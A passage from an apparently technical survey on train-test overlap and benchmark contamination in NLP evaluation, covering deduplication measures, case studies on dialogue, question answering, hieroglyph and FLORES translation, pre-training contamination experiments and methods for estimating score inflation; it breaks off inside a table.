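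If few pairs lie near the cut-off, moving it would hardly change the result. If many do, as in Kocur's corpus, deduplication can miss copies. After removing near-duplicates with MinHash, Kocur set aside 1% of the documents at random and measured their containment, the share of a document's 5-grams that occur anywhere in the training set. Of 2,944 documents, 51 had a containment of at least 0.9. These 51 were newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice, with a Jaccard index of about 0.75, and books that two libraries had scanned.

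Containment can also reveal a short text inside a long one. If an 800-token article includes a 40-token summary word for word, their Jaccard index on 5-grams is below 0.05, but the summary's containment is 1. Kocur moved every document with a containment of 0.5 or more into the training set and measured again, because each move could create new matches. After three rounds and 180 moves, the highest containment was 0.495. Kocur points out that neither search would find two editions of a book with different spelling.

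### Repeated dialogues

Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, used a simpler measure on DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. They treated each utterance as a collection of words, ignoring the order, and defined the overlap ratio of two utterances u and v as

$$R(u,v) = \frac{2\,|u \cap v|}{|u| + |v|}$$

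One training item has the context "Nice to meet you, Mr. Wilson", and a test item has the same context with "B ::" in front. Without commas and full stops, the contexts have 6 and 8 tokens and share 6, so R is 12/14, or 0.86. The reply in both items is "Tim, please. Please be seated", with a speaker mark added in the test version. Counting "please" once, the replies have 4 and 6 tokens and share 4, for a ratio of 0.80.

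Wen and colleagues take the lower of the two ratios, here 0.80, as the ratio for the whole item. This prevents two conversations that both begin with "hello" from looking like duplicates when their replies have nothing in common. However, it also misses replies that recur after a different context, which a system can memorise too.

The overlap ratio of two sets of words is always at least as high as their Jaccard index. The contexts above have a Jaccard index of 6/8, or 0.75, and an overlap ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.67. An auditor therefore can't use the same cut-off for both measures.

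In DailyDialog, 23.15% of the test items were identical to a training item, and in OpenSubtitles 34.49% were. Wen and colleagues trained the language model T5-small on each dataset and measured BLEU-2, which uses only single words and bigrams. When they removed test items with an overlap ratio above 0.80, the score fell from about 34 to 8 on DailyDialog and from about 15 to 3 on OpenSubtitles.

A rough calculation suggests that the model had memorised far less of OpenSubtitles than of DailyDialog. If it had reproduced every identical item in OpenSubtitles and scored 3 on the rest, its average would have been about 36, but the actual average was 15. The same calculation for DailyDialog gives 29, somewhat below the actual 34, and near-duplicates could account for the difference.

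The learning curves fit this explanation. On OpenSubtitles, BLEU-2 was still rising after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Few researchers train for that long, so the score they report depends heavily on when they stop. Two papers from 2021 reported BLEU-2 scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on OpenSubtitles, though they may also have used different test items because the dataset has no standard split.

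Some outputs were suspicious even without a count. When the context was "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model replied "Bob! I hear your team won the match", which matched the reference exactly. The model could not have inferred from the context that the other speaker was called Bob.

The duplicates came from how the data was collected. DailyDialog's conversations come from websites for English learners, and these sites probably share teaching material. OpenSubtitles groups subtitles by a film's IMDb number, but different versions of a film can have different numbers. The South Korean film *My Sassy Girl* and its American remake, for instance, share many lines.

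Deleting the duplicates would have left too few test items, so Wen and colleagues pooled the data and split it again. They compared whole dialogues or whole films and removed one of each overlapping pair until no pair's overlap exceeded the cut-off. They then assigned the remaining dialogues and films to training, validation and test sets and divided them into contexts and replies. Finally, they removed the few identical context-reply pairs that remained, such as "Thank you" followed by "You're welcome". The new DailyDialog test set has 6,955 items, up from 6,740, while the training set shrank from 76,052 items to 60,005.

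On the cleaned DailyDialog, six models scored between 5.4 and 8.7 BLEU-2. AdaLabel, whose developers had reported that it beat earlier systems on the overlapping data, scored 6.72, below the 7.33 of a plain network of the same type. On the cleaned OpenSubtitles, AdaLabel scored 5.66 and the plain network 4.89. This suggests that AdaLabel's training method may have some benefit, although Wen and colleagues doubt that it beats standard models, and it scored below two pretrained models on both datasets.

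### Repeated questions and answers

In question answering, the duplicates are often paraphrases, as Krishna and colleagues found in ELI5. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) looked for paraphrases in three datasets of factual questions that contained no exact duplicates. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, they listed up to 50 training questions with a similar answer, and annotators decided whether any of these was a paraphrase of the test question. Searching by answer can find paraphrases that share few words with the test question.

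| Dataset | Question also in training set | Answer also in training set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two. One test question, for example, asked who played Pink "in pink floyd the wall", while its training copy had "in the movie the wall". Two annotators agreed on 93% of another sample of 100.

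Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each type of question. FiD looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, while T5-11B and BART answer from what they learned in training. The nearest-neighbour system returns the answer to the most similar training question. The figures are percentages of answers on Natural Questions that match a reference exactly:

| System | All | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
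|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

T5-11B beats FiD on the repeated questions but does much worse on the others. BART does no better overall than a system that can only repeat training answers. Repeated questions make up about a third of the test and contributed roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points.

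Memorisation explains only part of the fall in scores from left to right in the table. Countries, small numbers and famous people are common answers, so they are likely to appear in the training set too. The questions in the last column therefore have more obscure answers and may be harder for any system. But a difference in difficulty can't explain why T5-11B leads FiD by 6 points on repeated questions and trails it by 25 on questions with new answers.

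### Hieroglyphs into German

Training and test sets can also share an answer but pair it with different questions. In translation, this means that the same reference has different sources. Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026) found this while trying to reproduce an earlier result, as they report in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*. In 2024, De Cao and colleagues had reported 61.5 BLEU for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, a remarkably high score given that the public data has only 18,669 usable training pairs. When Toutou and colleagues ran the released model, it scored 37.0.

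The public test set has just 50 items with both hieroglyphs and a German reference. Fifteen of these references occurred word for word in the training set, and normalisation revealed a sixteenth that differed only in its brackets. Toutou and colleagues scored the released model and four that they had trained themselves on the 16 matched items and the 34 clean ones. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the items:

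| Model | All 50 | 16 matched items | 34 clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 37.0 | 60.3 [37.9, 88.0] | 30.9 [16.2, 43.6] |
| Retrained with the original script | 42.2 | 77.5 [51.5, 93.4] | 33.8 [20.1, 48.2] |
| M2M-100, new recipe, faster learning | 46.8 | 83.8 [62.5, 100.0] | 37.3 [23.6, 49.8] |
| M2M-100, new recipe, slower learning | 47.3 | 77.9 [59.2, 92.8] | 39.2 [25.0, 50.9] |
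| mBART-50, new recipe | 41.9 | 72.8 [55.7, 92.4] | 33.7 [18.3, 47.1] |

Every model scored 29 to 47 points higher on the matched items. Toutou and colleagues write that the two intervals never overlap, but the released model's intervals overlap between 37.9 and 43.6. This overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, and the intervals for the other four models are clearly apart. However, all five models translated the same 50 items, so their results don't confirm the difference independently.

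The duplicates don't explain the original score of 61.5 BLEU either. Toutou and colleagues used one model's outputs to simulate test sets with different shares of matched items. A 32% share gave 46.5 BLEU, and a 50% share gave 52.0. The released model scored only 60.3 even on the matched items. De Cao and colleagues therefore probably used a different version of the model or a different test set, neither of which Toutou and colleagues could obtain.

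Thirteen of the 16 matched items are medical instructions such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk", said of a remedy), and short formulas like these may be easier to translate anyway. The matched references average 4.1 words, against 5.8 for the clean ones. A system that had properly learned the signs for "be drunk" would also translate them correctly. The gap of 29 to 47 points between matched and clean items therefore doesn't measure how many points came from memory.

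Toutou and colleagues argue that two retrieval baselines confirm the effect. The first uses the correct translation of each test item to retrieve the most similar reference from the training set. It scored 81.8 BLEU on the matched items and 0.0 on the clean ones. Because this baseline relies on the correct answer, its scores show only that the copies exist, not that the models used them. The second retrieves the translation of the training item with the most similar hieroglyphs, and it scored only 22.0 on the matched items. The neural models scored 60 to 84 on these items, so they must have done more than look up the most similar source text.

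All 33 documents that supplied test items had also supplied training items, and one had supplied 804. Toutou and colleagues next removed every training sentence that came from these documents, 28.4% of the training data, and trained one of their models further on the rest. Its score on the matched items fell only from 77.9 to 73.3.

They attribute this to the 8 matched references that also occur in other documents. For example, "Werde gekocht" ("be boiled") occurs 87 times in the training data. But the model had already learned from the deleted sentences and was tested after only 300 more steps at a low learning rate, so it may have remembered them. Training a new model without those documents would have been a better test. The count of 8 references is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on any model. Separating the documents still leaves half of the matches.

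Partial overlap had no visible effect on scores. A search with n-grams of eight characters flagged nine more test references that shared at least 70% of their n-grams with the training set. The paper describes BLEU as falling steadily as the overlap decreases, but one model scored 35.3 on these nine and 39.6 on the remaining 25. Nine references are too few to establish whether partial overlap affects scores.

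### Splitting by document, project or time

A split should keep together all items that share an origin, even if they are separate documents. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library classification, consists of texts that language models wrote from short briefs. In a pilot, eight models each wrote one text per brief for 600 briefs. After a random split, 598 of the 600 briefs had texts on both sides, so the texts had to be split by brief.

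For code, the shared origin is usually the project. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, compared three ways of splitting Java methods with their comments and names. A mixed split shuffles the methods from all projects, a cross-project split keeps each project on one side, and a time split trains on older methods and tests on newer ones. The training sets were equally large, and each pair of splits shared a set of test items, so the scores within each pair of rows are directly comparable. A Transformer wrote comments, while Code2Vec and Code2Seq named methods:

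| Shared test items | Training split | Transformer, BLEU | Code2Vec, F1 | Code2Seq, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed and cross-project | Mixed | 58.1 | 57.9 | 46.5 |
| Mixed and cross-project | Cross-project | 14.1 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Mixed and time | Mixed | 65.6 | 63.7 | 46.9 |
| Mixed and time | Time | 56.3 | 56.2 | 42.9 |

BLEU was 44 points higher when the training set included other methods from the test projects, even though Nie and colleagues had already removed exact duplicates. Removing near-duplicates as well didn't change their main findings. When the test projects were kept out of training, the share of generated comments that matched the reference exactly fell from 41.1% to 1.7%, so many comments probably recur within a project with different code, like the German formulas. Code2Vec, which picks a method name from the training set, scored higher than Code2Seq, which builds a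 name from parts, with the mixed split but lower when the projects were separate.

Whether those 44 points are an artefact depends on what the system is for. A developer with a half-documented project wants a tool to learn from the existing comments, but a tool for a new project has none to learn from. Nie and colleagues consider the time split the most realistic, because a tool in daily use can learn only from the past. Of the 18 earlier papers they reviewed, 15 used the mixed split and none used the time split.

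Splitting the files in order can also go wrong. Some training programs sort the files by name and hold out the last 1%. Kocur calculated that this would have set aside all 2,714 documents from one of the corpus's two sources, because its file names came last alphabetically. Most of the held-out text would have come from a source the model had never seen.

Splitting by target keeps references that recur across documents from appearing in both the training and test sets. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) proposed this for systems that turn English questions into database queries. Different questions often have the same query, so the usual split by question can leave the correct query for a test question in the training set. The paper replaced names and values in the queries with variables, then put all questions with the same query in the same set. Toutou and colleagues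 recommend a similar split for ancient languages, after a split by document. However, a hieroglyph test set without any repeated formulas would no longer resemble the medical papyri, so it is useful to score the repeated items separately as well.

Whichever unit the makers choose, they should check both sources and references for overlap afterwards. Carraro and colleagues kept whole articles of the Brazilian constitution out of the training set, but 27 of the 218 Portuguese segments in the legal test set still shared an 8-gram with the training data, which they attribute to stock legal phrases. Only one of the 218 Nheengatu segments did. Nheengatu has no single standard spelling, and the translated constitution has "istadu-ita" 63 times and "istadu-itá" 23 times, so a repeated phrase often fails to match. Counting again without the accents would show how many matches the spelling had hidden.

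## Overlap between benchmarks and pre-training corpora

When a benchmark comes with its own training set, anyone can search for text that appears in both the training and test sets. But modern language models learn mostly from other text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A model's developer chooses this text and often keeps it private, so outsiders, including the people who write and publish benchmarks, often can't check whether it contains the test set.

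### How test items enter the training data

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that test data can end up in training data. Researchers post test sets on public sites such as GitHub, where web crawlers collect them. Benchmark makers also build items from text that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Anyone who tests a model through a company's online service sends the company the test questions, which it may store and later use for training.

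Language models now write much of the training data. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models, the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describes a corpus that includes about 10 trillion tokens of such synthetic text. Benchmark problems can also enter a corpus through synthetic text if developers generate it from those problems.

These routes can bring different parts of an item into the corpus. Suppose a benchmark contains German news articles with English translations. A web archive may well contain the original German article without the translation, so the corpus gets only the source. If the benchmark also tests translation from English into German, the same article is the reference for that task, and the corpus lacks the source. A copy of the benchmark itself contains both, although many benchmarks store sources and references in separate files.

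When a pre-training corpus contains a test item's source text but not its answer, the overlap should help little, since the system still has to produce the answer. One example is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* that 11.25% of its items shared a 13-gram with a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The test supplies the passage anyway, and the passage's presence in the training data doesn't reveal whether the answer is yes or no.

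A reference that appears in the pre-training corpus without its source is more worrying in text generation, because outputs are scored against the reference. Auditors should therefore count sources and references separately here too, and check whether both occur in the same document.

### Four matching rules

The n-gram indexes described earlier make the search fairly easy. It is harder to decide how much text an item must share with the corpus to count as contaminated.

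The oldest common rule flags a benchmark item if it shares any 13 consecutive words (a 13-gram) with the training data. OpenAI used a version of this rule for GPT-3 in 2020, and it is still in use. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 13,565 practice tasks for models that work through a command line, and found no 13-gram overlap with the two benchmarks they tested their models on.

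In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) searched for 8-grams of subword tokens and flagged an item only if the longest match covered more than 70% of its source or reference. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead removed all spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character strings from each test item, and searched the training data for any of them.

The K2 Team used a more elaborate procedure. Their program splits each item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage. When it finds a matching 8-gram in a training document, it extends the match token by token, then scores the overlap, giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones. Short items have to match more closely than long ones. The program deletes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

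| Rule | Used by | What it flags | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram | Kim and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues | Any long quotation, even of a source without its answer | Items of fewer than 13 words; copies with frequent small edits |
| 8-grams, with the longest match above 70% | Kocyigit and colleagues | Nearly complete copies of a source or reference | Copies with a change near the middle |
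| Three random 50-character strings | OpenAI, for GPT-4 | Exact passages, whatever their spacing and punctuation | Edits inside the sampled strings; copied answers, which OpenAI did not check |
| 8-grams weighted towards rare ones, with a score of at least 0.85 | *K2-Horizon* | Near-exact copies, with less weight on stock phrases | Looser copies |

All four methods can miss a copy that most readers would call identical. For example, suppose a web page repeats a 20-word test sentence, made up entirely of five-letter words, with only the eleventh word changed. The longest unbroken match is ten words, so there is no shared 13-gram, and the match covers only 50% of the sentence. Without spaces, the sentence has 100 characters, and only one of its 51 50-character strings avoids the changed word. Three random draws would include that string about 6% of the time. The changed word also appears in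 8 of the sentence's 13 8-grams, so the weighted score would probably be below 0.85.

If the page had changed the last word instead, all four rules would probably have flagged the copy. The position of an edit matters less in a long article, which is likely to contain other unbroken runs of copied text. Translation benchmarks consist largely of single sentences, so a low count is weaker evidence that such a test is clean.

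### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) applied many n-gram rules to 13 benchmarks and seven models. They judged how useful each rule was by whether the models gained an advantage on the items it flagged.

Singh and colleagues found that rules based on the longest match gave a clearer signal of contamination than rules that added up all the matches in an item. This makes sense because unrelated texts often share short phrases but rarely share very long ones. Using longer n-grams or ignoring matches that were rare in the corpus left many contaminated items undetected. They also found that no single threshold worked well for every model and benchmark, and that contamination may have affected scores much more than developers had reported.

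However, as in the hieroglyph study, the flagged items may simply be easier. Separating the effect of memorization from that of difficulty requires training two models that differ only in whether their training data included the test set.

### Adding the test to the training data on purpose

Kocyigit and colleagues ran this experiment with translation. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 325 billion tokens each. English web text made up 60% of the data, text in eight other languages 35%, and translated sentence pairs 5%.

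Before adding anything, they removed the test items that were already in the data, about one in ten. The test items included FLORES sentences in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had deliberately left out of the corpus. Their overlap rule still flagged 900 of these 3,036 items, so nearly all the matches presumably came from the English side.

They then trained a clean baseline model of each size. To make a contaminated version, they continued training from an intermediate checkpoint of the baseline, replacing a small part of the data with test items. This took less than half the computing needed to train every model from scratch. It also removed some of the random variation between each contaminated model and its baseline, because the two shared their early training.

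The added items came from the WMT 2023 test sets for ten language pairs. The researchers varied three things:

- **Content:** the source alone, the reference alone, or both together in the format of the test.
- **Timing:** 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread evenly between 30% and 90%.
- **Repetition:** 1, 10 or 100 copies of each item.

Training on sources and references together always raised BLEU. The largest gain was about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one, and on average the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. Training on sources or references alone had small and inconsistent effects.

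Test items are also good translation examples, so some of the gain could have been real improvement. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with WMT 2024 data for five language pairs, which none of the models had been trained on. For models trained on complete items, the gain was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated 2023 test than on the clean 2024 test. That difference is a much better estimate of the inflation than the raw gain. For models trained on only sources or only references, scores changed by almost the same amount on both tests.

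Complete source-reference pairs in the test's own format raised scores the most. Sources and references inserted as separate texts raised scores less, but still more than references alone, even when they appeared at different points in training. A benchmark can therefore inflate scores even if its sources and references are stored in separate files. These comparisons used a single copy of each item, added late in training.

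When test items were added all at once, scores rose sharply, then fell as training continued. In German-to-English translation with 100 copies of the test items, BLEU peaked early at about 70 and fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Adding the items earlier caused higher peaks, but adding them later left a larger effect at the end of training. Spreading them throughout training generally had the largest final effect. This is also the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their training data. Studies that add test items only at the end of training may therefore measure a different effect from that of real contamination.

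More copies of complete test items, with source and reference together, raised scores more on average, although in some language pairs the gain shrank again with the most copies. Extra copies of a source or reference alone made little difference. Even a single copy noticeably affected the larger model, so deleting only the most frequent duplicates from a corpus is not enough to keep contamination from affecting scores.

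The models gained nothing lasting from contamination in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba. Even after 100 copies, the larger model's final scores stayed below 2 BLEU. A model seems to need some knowledge of a language before it can benefit from contamination in it. Beyond that point, more knowledge did not mean a larger gain. Contamination helped more with translation out of English, where the clean models were weaker, than with translation into English.

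MetricX, a learned metric, showed the same overall pattern as BLEU. The experiment used only one random initialization and one data order for each model size, so the results for individual language pairs are uncertain. It also can't show whether the effect keeps growing beyond 8 billion parameters. But the result of its main comparison is hard to attribute to these limitations, so an auditor with limited time should look first for documents that contain both the source and the reference.

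### How FLORES in one direction raises scores in others

FLORES has the same sentences in every language, so each Tamil sentence is the reference translation for its counterpart in every other language. A model that learned a Tamil sentence as the translation of an English one might also produce it when given the French version.

In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model whose documentation lists FLORES among its training data, with a Llama model of similar size and no reported FLORES training. On FLORES, Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU translating into eight of the 15 languages tested, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, it scored nearly zero from English into those three languages, so it could not really translate into them.

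Bloomz's scores depended on the target language. It scored almost zero when translating into Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu, but reached moderate scores when translating from them into languages whose references it had memorised. It had not been trained on Ewe or Māori, but still scored above 10 BLEU when translating from them into a few languages.

An input's surface similarity to the original source is a poor guide to whether it will trigger a memorised reference. Tan and colleagues replaced the Vietnamese sources with a machine translation from Portuguese, which had a BLEU of only 30.75 against the original Vietnamese, and Bloomz still scored 79.38 when translating them into Tamil. It scored only 62.18 with paraphrases that stayed much closer to the original wording, at 62.60 BLEU.

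Tan and colleagues suspected that names help to trigger recall. When they replaced every name in a sentence, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU and Llama lost about 10. They propose this as a test for memorisation, but they scored the outputs against the original references, so a system that translated the new names correctly would lose points too. A drop is evidence of memorisation only if it is much larger than a clean model's, and a model with a higher initial score can also drop further.

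In their other, more direct experiment, they trained Llama on FLORES between English and ten other languages, in both directions, until it had memorised much of the text. They then tested it on the 90 remaining directions among the 11 languages. BLEU rose in most of these, by up to 16 points, though it generally fell for translation into Vietnamese and Swahili. COMET, a learned metric that compares meaning, fell in every direction except into Māori and Xhosa, where the original model was already very poor. In many directions, then, BLEU rose while the translations were probably getting worse.

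This result differs from Kocyigit and colleagues' finding that references alone had little effect, probably because Llama and Bloomz had learned each reference as the answer to a translation request, while the isolated references in the earlier experiment had no request attached. Tan and colleagues also trained their model to an extreme degree of memorisation, so the 16 points don't show what a few stray copies in a web corpus would do. An auditor of FLORES still needs to search for a reference alongside translations in any language, since checking only the tested pair would miss this kind of contamination.

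### Rewriting the test sentences

If a high score depends on familiarity with a test, it should fall when the details change but the difficulty stays about the same. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to FLORES in *CULTIVAR*. They chose 200 sentences with at least two names each and had GPT-5.5 replace the people, places and events with ones from a particular country. An annotator who knew both the language and the country corrected each set. The benchmark covers 27 language-country combinations, all for translation into English.

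The researchers ran 32 open-weight models on both versions. For most of them, BLEU changed by less than 2 points in either direction. Two models fell much further:

| Model | Average change in BLEU | Original FLORES | Rewritten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | −9.68 | 53.18 | 45.64 |
| aya-expanse-8b | −8.87 | 50.51 | 44.50 |
| Hy-MT2-30B-A3B | −2.28 | 47.46 | 45.77 |
| Average of all 32 | −0.49 | 36.66 | 36.10 |

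The changes in the first column are averages over matched pairs. They differ from the gap between the other two columns because some languages have several rewritten versions. Seed-X was almost 6 points ahead of Hy-MT2-30B-A3B, the third-best model on FLORES, on the original sentences but slightly behind it on the rewritten ones. The 32 models otherwise ranked nearly the same on both tests, so rank correlation can be high despite a large change at the top.

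Chen and colleagues then searched the models' outputs for words that appeared only in the original references. If a model had memorised "Chicago", for example, it might write "Chicago" even after the source had changed to "Munich". Such words were rare in every model's output, with an average rate of 0.89%. The rate was 0.97% for aya-expanse-8b and 1.22% for Seed-X, which had the highest rate of the 32 models, but not by much. The researchers concluded that they had no direct evidence of memorised text.

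That test would not detect a model that had memorised the rest of the sentence and translated the new names correctly. A reader who checked Chinese-to-English outputs across three rewritten versions found 61 errors by Seed-X and 54 by Qwen3.5-9B, yet Seed-X scored 4.6 to 9.2 BLEU higher, which is another reason for suspicion. Seed-X may have learned the style or sentence structure of FLORES without storing particular sentences. The rewritten text could also be harder for some models for unrelated reasons, such as unfamiliar local names. I think overfitting to FLORES is the most likely explanation for drops this large, but a model can overfit without having seen the test items in training.

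### A gain that contamination did not explain

Kim and colleagues studied something easily confused with contamination, a corpus that uses the same words as the benchmark. They measured this with cross-entropy. If Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the share in the corpus, then

$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

The value is lower when the benchmark's frequent words are also frequent in the corpus. The researchers used it to select the 20% of documents in DCLM, a large web corpus, that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks. A 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on these documents averaged 62.39% on the benchmarks, compared with 58.26% for one trained on a random selection.

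The selection may have favoured documents that quoted the tests. To check this, Kim and colleagues first rescored both models without the items that shared a 13-gram with the corpus. The difference between the models was 4.16 points, almost the same as before, but they had removed only 161 of 36,934 items, so it could not have changed much.

Their second check was much more expensive. They deleted every document that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks, 0.13% of the corpus or roughly 800,000 documents, then repeated the selection and trained new models from scratch:

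| Training data | Selected documents | Random documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 62.39% | 58.26% | 4.13 |
| Matching documents removed | 62.17% | 58.77% | 3.40 |

Most of the advantage remained. The 0.73-point decline is within the variation that different random starting points can produce, and most of it comes from the random model's improvement. Copied test text therefore explains little or none of the gain. Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model trained on a corpus without overlap can't have memorised the test items. That holds only for copies their rule could find, and it may have missed paraphrases and items of fewer than 13 words.

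The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests, on which a model picks the answer it gives the highest probability, so the size of the gain may be different for text generation, but the lesson for an auditor still applies. A model can do unusually well on a news summarisation benchmark because its training data contained a lot of similar news, even if it contained none of the test articles.

### Paraphrases, translations and private corpora

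*K2-Horizon* states that its search will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. This is a growing problem because paraphrasing and translation are now standard ways to produce training data. The K2 Team used public web datasets from the Nemotron collection, and about three quarters of the tokens it kept from them were synthetic (rephrased pages, translations into English, and questions and answers generated from web documents). If a model has rephrased a page that quoted a test item, an n-gram search can remove the original page and leave the rephrased one.

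In the K2 Team's data, synthetic collections also had the highest rates of near-exact copies. The team's program flagged 0.026% of the documents in one collection and 0.017% in another, compared with 0.01% or less in nearly all the other datasets with matches. These rates are tiny, but they count only the copies the search could find.

A search by meaning can catch some of the rest. In *IronLLM*, a report on a small model for robots and cars, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) combined n-gram matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, even if they share few words. But two different questions on the same subject can also have similar embeddings, so someone still has to check whether a match is the same item.

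All of these searches require the corpus. Outsiders can instead give a model the beginning of a test item and check whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also check whether the model assigns high probability even to an item's most surprising words, or whether it assigns higher probability to a test set in its published order than in a shuffled one. Zhang and colleagues consider these methods useful but limited checks, partly because the results depend on how often the items appeared in the model's training data. A developer could also train a model not to reveal its training data.

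### What developers disclose

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who publish results on a public test should also publish either their training data or how much that data overlaps with the test. They compare this to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with their estimates. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and they are the only ones who can always search the training data.

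They cite GPT-4's results on problems from the programming site Codeforces as an example of why this matters. OpenAI had reported no contamination, but an outside check found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones. Ten problems are a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but a gap this large needs an explanation, and overlap figures for those problems would have made one easier to find.

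Of the 30 developers whose main models Zhang and colleagues reviewed, nine had provided enough information about overlap by September 2024. Four had released their training data, and five, including OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, had published an analysis or a description of how they filtered the data. Nine is a generous count because the researchers did not judge the quality of the methods, which they found inconsistent and often incomplete.

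Reports from 2026 still vary in how much they disclose, and *K2-Horizon* is among the most detailed. The K2 Team prepared 208 benchmarks for the search and removed matches for the 18 on which they report results. By the time of the report, they had found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, accounted for 85% of them. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had 5,218 matches in only 966 documents, so whole lists of test questions probably appeared in many of those documents.

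These numbers are counts of training documents, not the share of test items found in the corpus, so readers can't compare them with the 11.25% for BoolQ. The 18 benchmarks include no translation or summarisation tests. Anyone who wants to test these models on WMT or FLORES would have to repeat the search, which is possible because most of the data is public.

Yang and colleagues removed the overlapping items from their benchmarks and found that IronLLM's scores changed by no more than 2.5 points on most benchmarks. They conclude that contamination had a limited impact. That is reasonable for judging roughly how capable the model is, but less so for ranking it. Its base version leads the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B by 1.2 points on MMLU and 1.9 on GSM8K, so a 2.5-point change could reverse either result.

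## Estimating how much an artefact changed the reported quality

Finding an artefact in a fifth of a test set doesn't tell an auditor how many points it added to anyone's score. That requires a comparison with the score the same system would have had without the artefact, which nobody has observed. Researchers approximate it in four ways:

| Design | What it compares | What it estimates | What it can't separate |
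|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring flagged and clean items separately | One system on two groups of items | The gap between the groups | The artefact's effect and the items' difficulty |
| Removing flagged data and retraining | Two versions of a system on the same items | The effect of the removed data | The artefact's effect and that of having less data |
| Inserting the artefact on purpose | Two versions of a system on the same items | The effect of a known dose | Nothing in the experiment itself, but real exposure may differ from the dose |
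| Running a dummy baseline | A system that doesn't do the task with real ones | What the artefact alone can score | Whether real systems use the artefact |

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and 200 of them also occur in System A's training data. The metric scores each item from 0 to 100 and averages the results:

| | 200 flagged items | 800 clean items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
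| System A | 60 | 30 | 36.0 |
| System B | 45 | 33 | 35.4 |
| Control version of A | 40 | 30 | 32.0 |

A leads by 0.6 points on the whole test, but B leads by 3 on the clean items. A's scores on the two groups differ by 30 points, but the overlap may not account for all of that difference.

The control version shows why that would be wrong. Its developers trained it in the same way as A but without the 200 flagged items, and it still scores 10 points higher on them than on the rest. They are simply easier. The inflation is what remains after subtracting that difference:

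$$(60-30)-(40-30)=20 \text{ points on flagged items}, \qquad 0.2 \times 20 = 4 \text{ points overall}$$

A's clean score of 30 is also wrong, because it comes from a harder set of items. Without the overlap, A would have scored 32 on all 1,000 items, so the overlap inflated its score by 4 points. Subtracting the clean score from the full score of 36 overestimates the inflation at 6 points.

The control scores 3.4 points lower than B, but this establishes the ranking only if B wasn't trained on the flagged items. If it was, B needs its own control.

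An auditor without a control can sometimes use another system as a rough substitute. If B never saw the flagged items, its 12-point gap reflects difficulty alone, which would put A's inflation at about 18 points. OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on GPT-3. An overlap search flagged 29% of PIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday physical tasks, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean items. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, dropped by a similar amount, so the flagged items may have been easier.

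### When the clean subset is a worse estimate

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how far the score on a clean subset can be from the true score. They used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether the training data included certain test items, so the unexposed model in each pair gave the true score. They then simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and tried several corrections.

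One correction gives less weight to items that the model has probably memorised, which is a gradual version of dropping them. A second, combined method also estimates how the model would have answered those items without exposure, using another language model as a guide to their difficulty. These are the typical errors in points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge:

| Contaminated items | No correction | Less weight on memorised items | Combined method |
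|---|---|---|---|
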